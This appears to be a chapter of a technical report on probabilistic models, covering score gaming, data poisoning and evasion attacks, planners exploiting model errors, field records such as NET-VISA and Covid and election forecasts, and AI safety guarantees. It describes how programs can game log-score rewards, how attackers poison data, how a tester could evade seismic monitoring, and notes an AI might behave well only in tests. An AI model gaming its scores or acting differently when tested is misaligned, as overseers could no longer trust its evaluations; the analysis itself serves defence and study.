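The original pump program follows all three rules. It draws p from a proper prior and observes each day once, so its probabilities for all 2^100 possible records sum to one. But it is still a very poor model of a pump whose seal has worn out.

A normalised program can also get a perfect score without learning anything. If a language model sees the three tosses before it writes the program, the program can assign those tosses a probability of 1. The other seven possible data sets get 0, so the probabilities still sum to 1, and the reward is 0, the highest a normalised program can get. Scoring on fresh data prevents this, but the main experiment calculated the reward on the same tosses the model had seen.

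A program can raise its score even on fresh data by exploiting an irrelevant detail. Suppose a meter rounds the pump's flow to whole litres, but the model treats flow as continuous. A program could squeeze the probability around each whole number into a spike a thousandth of a litre wide, while keeping its total probability at one. This raises the density of every reading about a thousandfold, or by 6.9 in log score, though the spikes carry no information about the water. Modelling the rounded readings as whole numbers from the start prevents this.

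Forecasts of rare disasters are harder to test. Suppose a pump has a one-in-a-million chance of failing catastrophically each day. One program gives that figure, and another gives one in a billion. Over 1,000 new days without a failure, the accurate program loses 0.001 in log score and the other loses a thousandth of that. The accurate program has the better expected score because the other would lose heavily if the pump failed. But there is a 99.9% chance that the pump doesn't fail in that time, and then the wrong program scores better. Ignorant forecasters can pass calibration tests, but here even an author who knows the true risk would usually score better by understating it.

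## Experiments: attacks on the inputs and data of probabilistic models

A correct and honestly written program can still give wrong answers if someone tampers with its data. Suppose a pump ran for 200 days and failed on five of them. The pump program, with its uniform prior, allows three days between inspections if the chance of a failure in that time must be no more than 10%. If a saboteur deletes the five failure records, the remaining 195 records show no failures, and the program allows 21 days between inspections. A check for likelihood hacking would miss the tampering because the program's probabilities still sum to one.

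Security researchers call this *poisoning*. The term for altering an input that a finished model has to judge is *evasion*.

### Deleting and repeating records

Spam filters are unusually exposed to attack because anyone can send them mail. One such filter, SpamBayes, scores each email by how often its words appeared in earlier spam and earlier legitimate mail. *Exploiting Machine Learning to Subvert Your Spam Filter* (Nelson, Barreno and colleagues, 2008) showed that an attacker with access to only 1% of the messages it learned from could make it useless. A more focused attack kept particular emails from reaching a chosen victim.

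In more recent experiments, the attacker can only delete or repeat genuine records. Carreau, Naveiro and Caballero (2025), in *Poisoning Bayesian Inference via Data Deletion and Replication*, attacked data from a trial of small business loans and a set of house prices. Naveiro, Caballero and Maroñas (2026), in *Steering Bayesian Inference and Decisions through Data Poisoning*, attacked data from a soil survey and a radon survey, using only deletions. In all four cases, the attacker knew the data and the model.

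| Data | Records changed | Quantity attacked | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loans in Mexico | 20 of 16,560 | Average effect of a loan on profit | −4.71 | 6.28 |
| Boston house prices | about 7% of 404 | Effect of the number of rooms on price | 3.2 | 0.8 |
| Zinc in soil by the Meuse | 20 of 152 | Effect of frequent flooding on zinc | 0.42 | 0.05 |
| Radon in Minnesota homes | 7 of 919 | Expected health cost of leaving a home untreated | 2,188 | 1,976 |

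The attack on the radon survey lowered the expected cost of leaving the home untreated by about 10%. That put it below the 2,000 that treatment costs, which reversed the decision to treat the home. The attacker was not allowed to delete homes in the same county, but deleting homes elsewhere worked because the model estimates each county partly from the others, which normally makes better use of scarce data. However, Naveiro and colleagues chose this county because the decision there was fairly close, and a 10% drop would not have changed a clear-cut decision.

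A rough calculation suggests that the loan model was a poor fit even before the attack, though the result looks more alarming because the attacker changed only 0.12% of the records. If the groups with and without loans were about equal in size, each changed record moved the estimated effect by 0.55 on average, so its profit must have been around 4,500 away from its group's average. The width of the posterior after the attack implies that profits typically varied by only about 200. The model assumed that profits were normally distributed, in which case a value more than 20 standard deviations from the mean should practically never occur. A predictive check on the clean data could have revealed the poor fit before the attack.

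An auditor can measure how much each record matters. If a record counts w times, the posterior average of any quantity h changes with w at the rate

Cov(h, log-likelihood of the record)

where the covariance is taken over the posterior. Software can estimate this from the posterior samples it already has. For the pump with five failures in 200 days, the formula predicts that deleting one failure record lowers the average of p by 0.48 percentage points, and that deleting one clean day raises it by 0.015. The exact changes are almost the same. A failure record therefore matters about 33 times as much as a clean one, so an operator should protect failure records most carefully.

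Naveiro and colleagues suggest using their attacks to test how robust a decision is. Such an audit should recalculate the influences as it deletes records. In the soil survey, an attack that ranked the records only once did not reach its target even with 40 deletions, while the best methods nearly reached it with 20. An audit that ranks the records only once could therefore make a fragile conclusion look robust.

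### Defending the data

Removing duplicate records is not enough to stop these attacks. Carreau and colleagues point out that real data often contain genuine duplicates, and that an attacker can rely on deletions, which are much harder to detect. Keeping the prior secret may not help much either, since attacks on the house price data computed under two different priors changed similar records. A simple defence for a daily pump log is to number the days so that a missing one leaves a gap, but a survey of homes has no such sequence.

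A verifier can also allow for missing records in advance. If it receives 195 clean days and assumes that someone may have removed up to five failures, it can allow at most three days between inspections. This bound holds against any saboteur, including one who knows about it, as long as no more than five records are missing. As with guarantees over sets of models, protection against more possibilities makes the answer less useful. An operator whose pump really did have 195 clean days also gets three days instead of 21.

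The pump's bound is easy to calculate because its records come in only two kinds, but the radon survey has about 10^17 possible sets of seven homes, and each set would need its own run of inference. A search that finds no harmful set doesn't guarantee that none exists. *Generalization Certificates for Adversarially Robust Bayesian Linear Regression* (2025) proves generalization certificates, which are bounds on a model's prediction error with and without an attack, and reports that its robust posterior consistently did better under attack. These bounds don't limit how far poisoned data can move the posterior.

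To protect against bad data, statisticians have long used *heavy-tailed* likelihoods, which treat extreme values as unusual but possible. Suppose a gauge gives 100 pressure readings scattered around 5 bar with a standard deviation of 0.1, and a saboteur adds one reading of 15. If the model assumes normal errors, the estimated pressure rises by 0.1 bar, ten times its stated uncertainty. With a heavy-tailed Student's t-distribution (four degrees of freedom, scale 0.1), it rises by less than 0.0001 bar.

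A saboteur who knows about this defence can instead add ten readings of 5.2, which look ordinary. They raise the estimate by about 0.016 bar under the heavy-tailed model, compared with 0.018 under the normal one, so the heavy tails do little against this attack, although they stop the crude one.

Bharti, Dellaporta and colleagues (2026), in *Amortised and provably-robust simulation-based inference*, extend protection against extreme values to simulators whose likelihood has no explicit formula. They train a neural network on simulated data to learn the likelihood, then replace the usual Bayesian update with one that gives less weight to extreme observations. They prove that the method is robust to outliers. In one example, 10% of the observations were outliers on one side. The standard method's estimates of the distribution's spread and skewness were far off, while their method's estimates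 stayed close to the correct values.

Bharti and colleagues consider faulty instruments and human error, so their proof does not address a saboteur who plants ordinary-looking readings. They also note that tempered posteriors are not provably robust, because tempering reduces the weight of good and bad observations alike. With the false reading of 15 bar and a flat prior, tempering the normal model's posterior would widen its range but leave its centre at the same wrong value.

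Ignoring extreme values can be dangerous. A pressure reading of 15 bar may come from a saboteur, a broken gauge or a pump that is about to burst. A model that discounts the reading when it estimates normal pressure should therefore still report it to the operator.

### Altered inputs and reported uncertainty

Most of the evidence on evasion comes from *Bayesian neural networks*, which have a probability distribution over their weights instead of a single value for each weight. To classify an image, the software samples many networks from the posterior and averages their predictions. Several researchers expected this to help against attacks, because an altered image might be unlike the training data, in which case the sampled networks would disagree about it and the reported uncertainty would rise.

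*On the Robustness of Bayesian Neural Networks to Adversarial Attacks* (2022) supported this idea with experiments and a theory, although the theory covers only infinitely large networks. The reported accuracy on handwritten digits under a strong attack was 97%. In *Attacking Bayes*, Feng, Rudner and colleagues (2024) found errors in the code for the attacks, including numerical problems that left the attacks with no useful direction for changing many of the images. After they corrected the errors, accuracy fell to about 2%.

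Feng and colleagues then trained their own networks. One trained with Hamiltonian Monte Carlo, the most faithful of the inference methods they used, classified 99.3% of clean digits correctly. When an attack could change each pixel by up to 30% of the range from black to white, the network's accuracy fell to 0.6%, compared with 1.1% for an ordinary neural network. For small colour photographs, changes of about 3% per pixel cut the accuracy of three Bayesian methods from around 94% to between 4% and 5%.

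To test whether the uncertainty rose when the answers became wrong, they mixed equal numbers of clean and altered images and discarded the most uncertain images first. The score was the accuracy on the remaining images, averaged over all discard rates from 0 to 99%. It would be about 87.5 if altered images were detected perfectly, 50 if images were discarded at random, and 12.5 if clean images were always discarded first. The table gives the scores against an attacker who tried to make the network both wrong and confident.

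| Inference method | Digits | Clothing | Colour photographs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hamiltonian Monte Carlo | 60 | 41 | not tested |
| Monte Carlo dropout | 27 | 29 | 20 |
| Variational inference over weights | 20 | 25 | 20 |
| Variational inference over functions | 18 | 24 | 20 |

The score is below 50 in every case but one, so the network was usually more certain of its wrong answers than of its right ones. The exception is Hamiltonian Monte Carlo on digits, where the uncertainty was still somewhat useful for detecting wrong answers. Feng and colleagues overlook this case when they describe all the methods as failing and close to the minimum. The exception suggests that part of the problem lies in approximate inference, but the same method scored below 50 on clothing, and it is practical only for networks with up to a few hundred thousand parameters.

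An attacker can get past the uncertainty check without knowing that it exists. When Feng and colleagues changed the digits in 40 repeated steps, aiming only for wrong answers, the three approximate methods scored between 25 and 39. After a single step, the scores were between 75 and 89, so testing only this weaker attack would have made the uncertainty seem to work well.

Arce, Naveiro and Ríos Insua (2025), in *Evasion Attacks Against Bayesian Predictive Models*, tested attacks that raise or lower a model's uncertainty. In one experiment, a winery reports slightly altered chemical measurements to a rating agency that uses a Bayesian neural network. The alteration raised the predicted chance of a quality score above 7.5 from almost zero to over 90%. In another experiment, they found it easier to make a network unsure about familiar images than confident about unfamiliar ones. If a safety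 system hands over to a backup when uncertainty is high, a saboteur could raise the uncertainty to trigger unnecessary handovers until the operator stops trusting the uncertainty alarm.

Most of these attackers had full access to the model. Arce and colleagues also tested attackers who knew less and tried to raise the wine's estimated market value to 3. An attacker who had the data but not the network's design did almost as well as one who knew everything. An attacker with only a third of the data missed the target by 0.73. With the seven most informative of the eleven measurements, the attacker missed by 0.43, and with the seven least informative, by 1.36. Arce and colleagues call this last attack reasonably effective, but the estimated value started at about 1.4 in their main experiment, so the attack probably moved it only a small part of the way to 3. Protecting the most informative measurements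 therefore looks worthwhile.

Some defences change how the network is trained. *Bayesian Inference with Certifiable Adversarial Robustness* (2021) trains a network to give correct answers for every small change to an input, and uses interval calculations to prove that it does so for particular images. These were the first such guarantees for Bayesian neural networks on digits, clothing and colour photographs. Such a proof holds even if the attacker knows the defence. But Feng and colleagues note that certified guarantees cover only much smaller changes than standard attacks use. They say that nearly a decade of attempts has produced only one defence that still works against the larger changes, *adversarial training*, in which the network learns from attacked examples.

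*A unified Bayesian framework for adversarial robustness* (2025) instead includes the attacker in the model. The model assumes that each training input has an unseen altered version, and averages over what that version might be. This takes extra computation during training but none when the model is used. The protection depends on correctly describing the changes an attacker could make. Naveiro and colleagues point out that defences of this type do not yet cover poisoned data.

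These results apply directly to probabilistic programs with neural components, such as one that reads images from a camera. An image has hundreds or thousands of pixels, and tiny changes to all of them can add up. An attacker has less to manipulate in a program with a few readable unknowns, such as the pump program, whose only input is a list of failures and clean days.

### Attacks on amortised inference

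Amortised inference can add a weakness even when the program is a good model, because an attacker can target the network trained to approximate the posterior. Gloeckler, Deistler and Macke (2023), in *Adversarial robustness of amortized Bayesian inference*, found that barely noticeable changes to the observations could drastically change the posterior that the network returned, on several benchmark problems and a model from neuroscience.

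Running the simulator with unknowns drawn from the altered posteriors produced data that looked highly unrealistic. This suggests running a predictive check on each returned posterior as a practical safeguard. An attacker who knows about the check could look for a change that passes it, but would then have to find a wrong explanation that still reproduces the data.

Gloeckler and colleagues' own defence penalises the network during training if small changes in the observations change its posterior too much. This made the networks more robust but, according to *Robust Amortized Bayesian Inference with Self-Consistency Losses on Unlabeled Data* (2025), reduced their accuracy somewhat. An engineer has to choose the penalty carefully, because some small changes in the data should change the posterior. For example, a slight drop in pressure may be the first sign of a worn seal.

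### Planners that exploit their own model

A planner can exploit its model's errors even without an attacker. *Towards Safe World Models* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of safety research on learned world models, describes how optimisation can favour actions whose results the model predicts too optimistically. The predicted return for each plan is the true return plus an error. Even if the errors average zero, the plan with the highest prediction probably has an error that makes it look better than it is, as in the earlier example of a planner that examined 10,000 plans. The errors also tend to be larger for plans unlike those in the training data, so the more plans the planner compares, the more likely it is to pick an unfamiliar one.

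Suppose true returns are normally distributed with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and the model's errors have a standard deviation of 1 for familiar plans and 3 for unfamiliar ones. The plan with the highest predicted return out of 1,000 then has the following returns on average.

| Plans compared | Predicted return | Actual return |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 familiar | 4.6 | 2.3 |
| 1,000 unfamiliar | 10.2 | 1.0 |

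If the planner can choose from both groups, it will nearly always pick an unfamiliar plan, which is predicted to yield 10.2 but actually yields 1.0. It would do better if it ignored the unfamiliar plans. WorldCoder's faulty program for Montezuma's Revenge, which let the player fly, would likewise have given a planner easy routes that did not exist in the game.

A common defence is to train an *ensemble*, several models of the same environment, and treat the differences between their predictions as an estimate of the error. The planner then subtracts a penalty based on this estimate from each prediction. Wang and colleagues list MOPO, which penalises uncertain predictions in this way, among the defences for learned models.

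The right penalty depends on how many plans the planner compares. In the example, with a penalty of four times the typical error, the planner usually picks a familiar plan if it compares 1,000 plans of each kind. If it compares a billion of each, the largest errors outweigh the penalty, and it nearly always picks an unfamiliar plan. That plan returns about 1.9 on average, while the best-looking familiar plan would have returned 4.3. So a penalty that worked in testing can fail after the planner is upgraded, even if the world model stays the same.

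Bayesian inference can correct the predicted returns. Given the assumed spreads, the posterior average return is half the predicted return for a familiar plan and a tenth of it for an unfamiliar one. If a planner chooses the plan with the highest posterior average, it gets that return on average, however many plans it compares. This works only if the assumed spreads are right. If the unfamiliar plans' errors were three times as large as the planner assumed, it would again mostly choose plans whose returns the model had overestimated.

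Penalties for disagreement also fail if the models share an error. Models trained on the same data may all miss the same rare fault, and a planner that avoids disagreement then tends to choose plans that they all misjudge in the same way. Feng and colleagues' attacks on image classifiers used a similar search to find images that most of the sampled networks confidently misclassified.

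## Field records: deployed models compared with what happened

A few deployed probabilistic models have public records that can be compared with what happened. These models list the world's earthquakes and explosions, estimate the effect of Covid-19 restrictions, forecast American presidential elections, and generate tests for self-driving cars.

### NET-VISA and the nuclear test ban

The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty of 1996 bans all nuclear explosions. It has not entered into force, but the organisation set up to verify it, CTBTO, already runs a worldwide monitoring network. CTBTO's *Annual Report 2025* (2026) lists 293 certified stations out of a planned 321. Software at a data centre in Vienna produces a list of events that could have caused the stations' signals, and analysts then correct it.

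For years that software was Global Association. It missed nearly a third of the seismic events that mattered for the treaty, and about half of the events it reported were spurious. Arora, Russell and Sudderth began work on a Bayesian replacement in 2009 and described it in *NET-VISA* (2013).

A station reports a detection when the ground suddenly moves more than it did shortly before. As many as 90% of detections are false. In one test week, the stations reported about 120,000 detections, and the analysts confirmed 832 events. As with BLOG's urn, both the number of events and the source of each detection are unknown. In simplified form, the model is:

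```
number of events ~ Poisson(4.6 per hour)
for each event:
    place     ~ 99.9% based on past events, 0.1% anywhere on Earth
    depth     ~ Uniform(0, 700 km)
    magnitude ~ at least 2, ten times rarer per extra unit
    for each station and each of 14 wave types:
        detected ~ Bernoulli(depends on magnitude, depth, distance)
        if detected: time, direction, strength ~ prediction + error
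each station also reports noise and echoes of earlier detections
```

NET-VISA scores each possible event by dividing the probability of the data if the event happened by their probability if its detections were only noise or echoes. Starting from a single detection, the software uses the arriving wave's direction and steepness to estimate roughly where it came from, places a trial event there, and looks for other detections that fit. It then repeatedly reassigns detections, adjusts each event's place, time and size, and deletes events with scores below 1. An event's score falls if a station should have picked it up but didn't. Older methods typically ignored such missing detections.

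NET-VISA outputs only the most probable list of events that its search can find, not the full posterior. For one event near New Zealand, the posterior had several peaks. The list placed the event at a peak more than 200 km from the analysts' location and did not show that other locations were almost as likely.

In the test week, NET-VISA found 88.5% of the events that analysts confirmed, compared with 69.7% for Global Association, without reporting more false events. The data centre then ran its own trials, one over three ordinary months and one during the aftershocks of Japan's Tohoku earthquake. The table shows how many confirmed events each program missed and how many of its reported events matched nothing in the analysts' bulletin.

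| | Three months from June 2012 | 27.5 hours in March 2011 |
|---|---|---|
| Events in the analysts' bulletin | 7,898 | 1,078 |
| Missed by Global Association | 1,977 | 331 |
| Missed by NET-VISA | 1,084 | 216 |
| Unmatched, Global Association | 6,537 | 461 |
| Unmatched, NET-VISA | 6,761 | 14 |

NET-VISA therefore missed 45% fewer events in the ordinary months, less than the 60% reduction that Arora and colleagues report for their test week. Neither program could have found 340 of the missed events, because the stations' software had not picked up enough of their signals. Excluding those events, NET-VISA missed 55% fewer. Half of the events NET-VISA listed still matched nothing in the bulletin.

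Some of those unmatched events were real. Arora and colleagues also compared the lists with regional bulletins, which draw on many more stations. Of 132 events in the continental United States, the CTBTO analysts' list included about four and NET-VISA's about 19. NET-VISA did worse than the older program on very deep earthquakes. It found five of the 12 between 500 and 600 km down, while the older program found seven. NET-VISA's uniform prior for depth doesn't account for deep earthquakes occurring only in certain regions.

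The improvement lasted in daily use. Since January 2018, analysts have reviewed NET-VISA's additional events after finishing Global Association's list. Between July 2018 and July 2019, NET-VISA's own list contained 86% of the events in the final bulletin, compared with 70% for Global Association's. NET-VISA's share was also 86% in the 2012 trial.

Replacing the older program has taken much longer. The title of a June 2023 talk, *Current Status of NET-VISA Toward the Operational use for Nuclear Explosion Monitoring* (Miljanovic Tamarit, 2023), still described the software as on its way to operational use. In 2025, sixteen years after the project began, the treaty states' technical working group agreed that analysts should start from NET-VISA's list instead. CTBTO reports that the change was approved, but not that it has been completed.

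### Retraining every week or every ten years

The approved version differs from the one analysts had been using. NET-VISA used to relearn most of its seismic priors every week from the analysts' recent bulletins, to follow changes in the stations and their surroundings. Experts had worried that an error in one week's training could disrupt operations. Shashkin, Khukhuudei and colleagues (2025), in *Software Engineering Aspects of Modifying and Enhancing NET-VISA*, propose instead using priors from long records and keeping them for a year or more.

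Shashkin and colleagues report that, on about eight weeks of data, NET-VISA found 78% of the analysts' events with priors from ten years of records, up from 77%. A combined error measure, in which a missed event counts about ten times as much as a false one, fell from 0.233 to 0.228. These gains are small, so stability is the stronger reason for changing the priors.

A ten-year average adapts more slowly when a station changes. CTBTO worked on 62 projects to replace or renovate station equipment in 2025 alone, and the average mixes data from a station's old sensors with data from its new ones. But a short run of bad data now has less influence. Weekly learning also risked feedback, since the bulletins that trained NET-VISA came partly from NET-VISA's own candidate events.

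Large earthquakes violate another of the model's assumptions, that events are independent. Arora and colleagues note that aftershocks near Tohoku were five times as frequent as earthquakes normally are worldwide. NET-VISA needed a machine with 160 processor cores to keep up with them in almost real time, whereas six cores were enough in ordinary periods.

### A tester who wants to be missed

A state would gain little by testing in secret at a place with no history of earthquakes, even though the prior makes an event there unlikely. Because 0.1% of the prior is spread evenly over the Earth, the density anywhere is at least a thousandth of what an even spread would give. This lowers an event's log score by at most ln 1000, or 6.9, relative to an even spread. For the event near New Zealand, single detections at two Australian stations added about 13 and 15. When the data centre reran its 2013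 data, North Korea's nuclear test of that year received a total log score of 821.5, after a location penalty of 12.7.

Setting off the device just after a large earthquake would work better. The shaking can hide even magnitude 6 aftershocks from most stations. In the published model, each station's chance of detection stays constant, so missed detections at the shaken stations would count as evidence against an explosion. The tester would have to keep a device ready and wait for a suitable earthquake, possibly for years.

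A third method, called decoupling, is to explode the device in a large underground cavity, which muffles the shock. In February 2026, the United States accused China of doing this on 22 June 2020, according to Qubit's *Hogyan lehet eltitkolni egy nukleáris tesztet?* (2026), a Hungarian news article. CTBTO replied that it had detected nothing that day with the characteristics of a nuclear test, and that its network can detect explosions equivalent to 500 tonnes of TNT or more. Indian Defense News' *US Reveals New Seismic Evidence in Claim of Covert Chinese Nuclear Test* (2026) adds that an American official later cited a magnitude 2.75 signal recorded in Kazakhstan. CTBTO described two very small events 12 seconds apart, too weak to identify with confidence. China denies the accusation, and the public evidence does not settle it.

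NET-VISA's high detection rates do not apply to events this small. It found 89% of the 36 events between magnitude 2 and 3 in the test week, but the network had recorded those events well enough for analysts to confirm them. In the regional comparison, it found only 20% of American events between 2.5 and 3.0 on a local magnitude scale. Finding an event also doesn't establish that it was nuclear.

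In October 2025, the CTBTO claimed that its network would detect any nuclear test anywhere (CTBTO, 2025), which is hard to reconcile with the 500-tonne threshold. It also noted that the network had detected all six declared tests of this century. A network with only a 61% chance of detecting each test would still detect all six about 5% of the time. The count also includes only tests that a government announced, and all six took place before analysts began using NET-VISA.

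*Signal-based Bayesian Seismic Monitoring* (2017) introduces a successor, SIGVISA, that works directly with the recorded ground motion, which could lower the detection threshold. SIGVISA found many additional small events at the same precision as existing systems and cut the average location error to a quarter of theirs. It can use the similarity between waves from events at the same place, as seen in five North Korean tests. This would help least with a first explosion at a new site.

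### Estimating what lockdowns achieved

In March 2020, researchers at Imperial College London released a Stan model of how much government measures had slowed Covid-19. It was separate from the Imperial simulation that had influenced British policy earlier that month. Seth Flaxman, Swapnil Mishra and colleagues published a revised version in *Nature* in June, using data from 11 European countries up to 4 May.

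The model worked backwards from deaths, because testing was too patchy for case counts to be reliable. It assumed that roughly 1% of infected people die, with some variation between countries, and that death comes about 23 days after infection on average. A hundred deaths a day therefore point to about 10,000 infections a day some three weeks earlier. Infections in turn depended on R, the average number of people whom each infected person infects. Each country started with its own R₀, and R could change only when the government introduced one of five measures, such as closing schools or imposing a lockdown:

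R = R₀ × exp(−total effect of the measures in force)

Flaxman and colleagues estimated that R had fallen from an average of 3.8 to 0.66, that lockdown alone reduced it by 81%, and that the measures together had prevented about 3.1 million deaths by early May. No later data could confirm the last figure, because it compares Europe with a hypothetical Europe in which people carried on as before while millions died.

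The estimated number of infections was easier to check. The March version estimated that 15% of Spain's population had already been infected, with a 95% range from 4% to 41%. A national antibody survey in late April and early May found about 5%, so the estimate was about three times as high as the survey's result, though its range included that result. The *Nature* version estimated 5.5% for 4 May, close to the survey's result, but it came out after the survey's first results.

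Most of the criticism was about how much each measure had contributed. Governments introduced their measures within days of one another, and the time from infection to death varies by weeks, so the daily death counts blur the measures' effects together. Kristian Soltesz and colleagues reran the original code and argued in *Nature* that the data could not reliably separate the effects of individual measures, although the measures had clearly helped. Sweden never imposed a lockdown, but transmission fell there too. The model gave the last measure in each country an extra effect specific to that country, so it attributed most of Sweden's decline to a ban on public events, although it estimated little effect from such bans elsewhere.

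Flaxman and colleagues replied in the same journal and stood by their main conclusion that the measures, and lockdowns in particular, had greatly reduced transmission. This conclusion is reasonable for the measures as a whole, but other analyses give less support to the figure for lockdown. Simon Wood loosened the model's assumptions about how R could change and found that fatal infections in Britain were probably already falling before the lockdown of 24 March. Vincent Chin, John Ioannidis and colleagues compared the model with another from Imperial College, which used data on people's movements. The second model fitted the data better, and in it lockdown had little or no benefit because R was already low when lockdown began. However, lockdown works largely by reducing movement, so its effect is hard to separate from that of movement in such a model.

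These disagreements show that a model can fit the data well and still be misspecified. A model in which R drops suddenly on the day of a lockdown can produce nearly the same deaths in April as one in which R declines gradually over the week before. A forecaster could use either model to predict the next week's deaths, but a government deciding whether to impose another lockdown would get opposite advice from the two.

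Transmission then changed. Mrinank Sharma and colleagues studied Europe's second wave and found that closing businesses and schools and banning gatherings reduced transmission by less than in the first. They attributed this to the precautions that people and organisations had already adopted. Nicholas Davies and colleagues estimated that the Alpha variant, which spread through England in late 2020, had an R 43% to 90% higher than that of earlier variants. Measures that had held R at 0.66 would then have left it between 0.94 and 1.25, so the same lockdown might no longer have stopped the epidemic. Later models from the Imperial group, including one for American states, allowed R to drift from week to week, so they could follow such changes without representing their causes.

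### Forecasting a presidential election

*The Economist* published a forecast of the 2020 American election from a Stan model it had developed with Andrew Gelman and Merlin Heidemanns of Columbia University. The model combined a prior based on economic and political conditions with state and national polls. It treated opinion in each state as a random walk, with similar states tending to move together.

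The treatment of polling error matters most in such a model. If 100 polls each interview 1,000 people at random, their average has a sampling error of only about 0.16 percentage points. But if all the polls reach too few supporters of one candidate, averaging does not remove that error. The model therefore included separate terms for the pollster, the interviewing method and the population sampled, as well as an error common to all polls in a state, which was correlated between states.

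On the eve of the election, the model gave Joe Biden a 97% chance of winning. It predicted about 356 electoral votes, with a 95% range of 259 to 415, and 54.4% of the two-party vote. Biden won with 306 electoral votes and 52.3%, losing Florida and North Carolina, where the model had favoured him. According to a review by the American Association for Public Opinion Research, national polls in the last two weeks overstated his lead by 3.9 points on average, and the overall polling error was the largest in 40 years. An error of that size would be about 12 times the sampling error in the example above, so a model that included only sampling error would have given it almost no probability.

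The result still does not show that 97% was the right probability. Biden would not have won an electoral college majority if about 43,000 votes in three states had gone the other way. Gelman's group and *The Economist* produced a new version for 2024. Its final forecast gave Kamala Harris a 56% chance of winning, and Donald Trump won.

Two elections can say very little about such probabilities. The forecasts gave the actual winners 97% and about 44%, while a coin toss would have given each 50%. A gambler who bet on the model against the coin would have multiplied her money by

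(0.97 × 0.44) ÷ (0.5 × 0.5) ≈ 1.7

which is far from the 20 that would count as strong evidence. Suppose that a forecaster always gives the favourite 97%, but favourites really win 80% of the time. Even a gambler who knew the correct figure would need about 13 elections on average to reach a score of 20, which is more than 50 years.

Results from individual states add less evidence than they appear to. If the errors in all 51 contests (the states and the District of Columbia) had a pairwise correlation of 0.75, their average would be as uncertain as the average of only 1.3 independent contests. Vote shares are more informative than winners because they show the size of a miss, but a polling error shared across states can still be observed only once every four years.

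### From simulation to the test track

In 2020, Daniel Fremont and colleagues compared a simulator with a real car. They used Scenic to describe situations in which a pedestrian crosses the car's path, leaving details such as positions and timing random. Their software ran many tests of these situations in a simulator and measured how close each came to violating a safety requirement. They then recreated selected tests at a proving ground in California, with a self-driving car and a pedestrian dummy.

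Of the tests that were unsafe in simulation, 62.5% were also unsafe on the track, while 93.3% of those that were safe in simulation were also safe on the track. The simulator was therefore useful for choosing which track tests to run, since they are slow and expensive.

The same figures are weak evidence for a safety guarantee. The percentages could come from as few as five of eight tests and 14 of 15. With those counts, the 95% confidence interval for a safe verdict would run from 68% to almost 100%. The researchers also chose the tests deliberately, so the percentages do not estimate how often verdicts would carry over for randomly generated scenes.

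Even a small error rate among the scenes judged safe could matter more than the false alarms. Suppose that a simulator judges 980 of 1,000 scenes safe and 20 unsafe, and that the track results apply to all of them. About 65 of the scenes judged safe would be unsafe in reality, compared with 12 or 13 of those judged unsafe, so nobody would have had a reason to test most of the dangerous scenes.

Andrea Stocco and colleagues later tested a small-scale physical car against a detailed digital copy, also with mixed results. They found important differences between the two, but for some kinds of tests the simulated results carried over well enough to make physical tests unnecessary. Edward Kim, with Fremont and others, proposed a cheaper check that searches labelled recordings of real traffic for scenes matching a Scenic program. Engineers can then see whether a perception system that failed in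 simulation also fails on the real images. This works only for situations in the recordings.

### Feedback, influence and incentives

The speed of feedback differed greatly, and so did its relevance to the decision that depended on the model.

| Model | When errors became visible | Could it change the outcome? | Who could gain from its errors? |
|---|---|---|---|
| NET-VISA | Days for earthquakes, perhaps never for a hidden test | It can deter a test or lead a tester to plan around it | A state testing in secret |
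| Imperial model | Weeks for deaths, never for deaths prevented | Yes, through policy and public caution | Supporters or opponents of a measure |
| Election forecast | Once every four years | Possibly, through turnout and donations | Campaigns and people who bet |
| Scenic tests | As soon as the track test ended | Yes, if engineers fix the car | A developer who wants the car to pass |

When a model influences behaviour, its record becomes harder to interpret. If a warning about an epidemic leads people to stay at home, deaths may fall below the forecast even if it was right about what would have happened without the warning. Election forecasts may also affect turnout. In experiments by Sean Westwood, Solomon Messing and Yphtach Lelkes, people who were shown a forecast as a probability of winning became more confident about the result, and lopsided odds could make them less likely to vote.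 A forecast of 97% could therefore slightly reduce the favourite's chance, and a model fitted only to polls would not include that effect.

An opponent can exploit a model without understanding it. Restrictions slowed every variant of the virus, but the more transmissible ones kept spreading under measures that stopped the others, so the measures changed which variant a model had to describe. A state hiding a nuclear test can exploit a model deliberately by choosing the test's place, time and cavity. NET-VISA's detection rates, however, come from thousands of events that were mostly earthquakes, whose timing and location did not depend on where the stations were.

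## Expert argument: should AI safety guarantees rest on such models?

NET-VISA has a long track record because earthquakes happen every day. There is no comparable record for AI systems more capable than the people overseeing them, so the case for basing their safety on world models relies mostly on argument.

### The case for an explicit model

Tests cover only a tiny part of what users can do. A vocabulary of 10,000 words allows 10^80 different 20-word prompts. In the 2024 programme thesis for ARIA, which Ammann later revised, Dalrymple adds that users can build systems in which a language model calls itself repeatedly, which multiplies the possibilities again. An AI system might also recognise features that occur only in tests and behave well only when they are present. Using a verifier to check every proposed action against a world model removes the need to assume that the system will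 behave in use as it did in tests.

Dalrymple and colleagues compare AI with bridges. About a quarter of the bridges built in the 1870s collapsed within the decade, and they credit a deeper theory of civil engineering with bringing the failure rate below 0.4% per decade. Better materials and inspections must have helped too. Also, unlike a bridge, an AI planner in effect searches for errors in the model its designers rely on.

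They also argue that every safety strategy relies on assumptions about the world, and that a world model makes them explicit. An operator who trusts a pump after 100 clean days assumes that day 101 will be like them. The pump program expresses that assumption as a constant p, so an inspector who knows about seals can object to it. Regulators in other safety-critical industries already challenge developers' assumptions in this way.

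This argument answers the complaint that world models depend on unproved assumptions, since tests depend on them too. It doesn't show that a guarantee based on a model will be strong enough to use. Making assumptions explicit helps only if somebody can check them, and a model of a city would contain thousands.

Engineers could also reuse a specification and a verification method for each new AI system at much lower cost than thorough testing, which has to start again each time. How much they save depends on how long the world model stays accurate.

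### Modelling bodies as well as machines

Critics of the framework reply that nobody can write adequate models for many of the most serious risks. Dalrymple and colleagues propose, for example, an AI system that checks whether the risk of harm from a DNA sequence is below a conservative limit. To work for any sequence, the system would have to predict what a new virus does in a human body. In 2022, researchers at the University of Illinois simulated 20 minutes in the life of a bacterium with a minimal set of genes. A human body has about 36 trillion cells, many of them far more complicated than that bacterium.

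Even if modellers knew the rules, they would lack the data. In 2024, researchers at Google and Harvard published a map of one cubic millimetre of human brain, about a millionth of the whole. The map took up 1.4 petabytes, so a whole brain at the same level of detail would take about 1.4 million petabytes. Dalrymple and colleagues concede that even a perfect model of physics would not reveal whether a molecule is toxic, because that depends on facts about human cells that must be inferred from observations.

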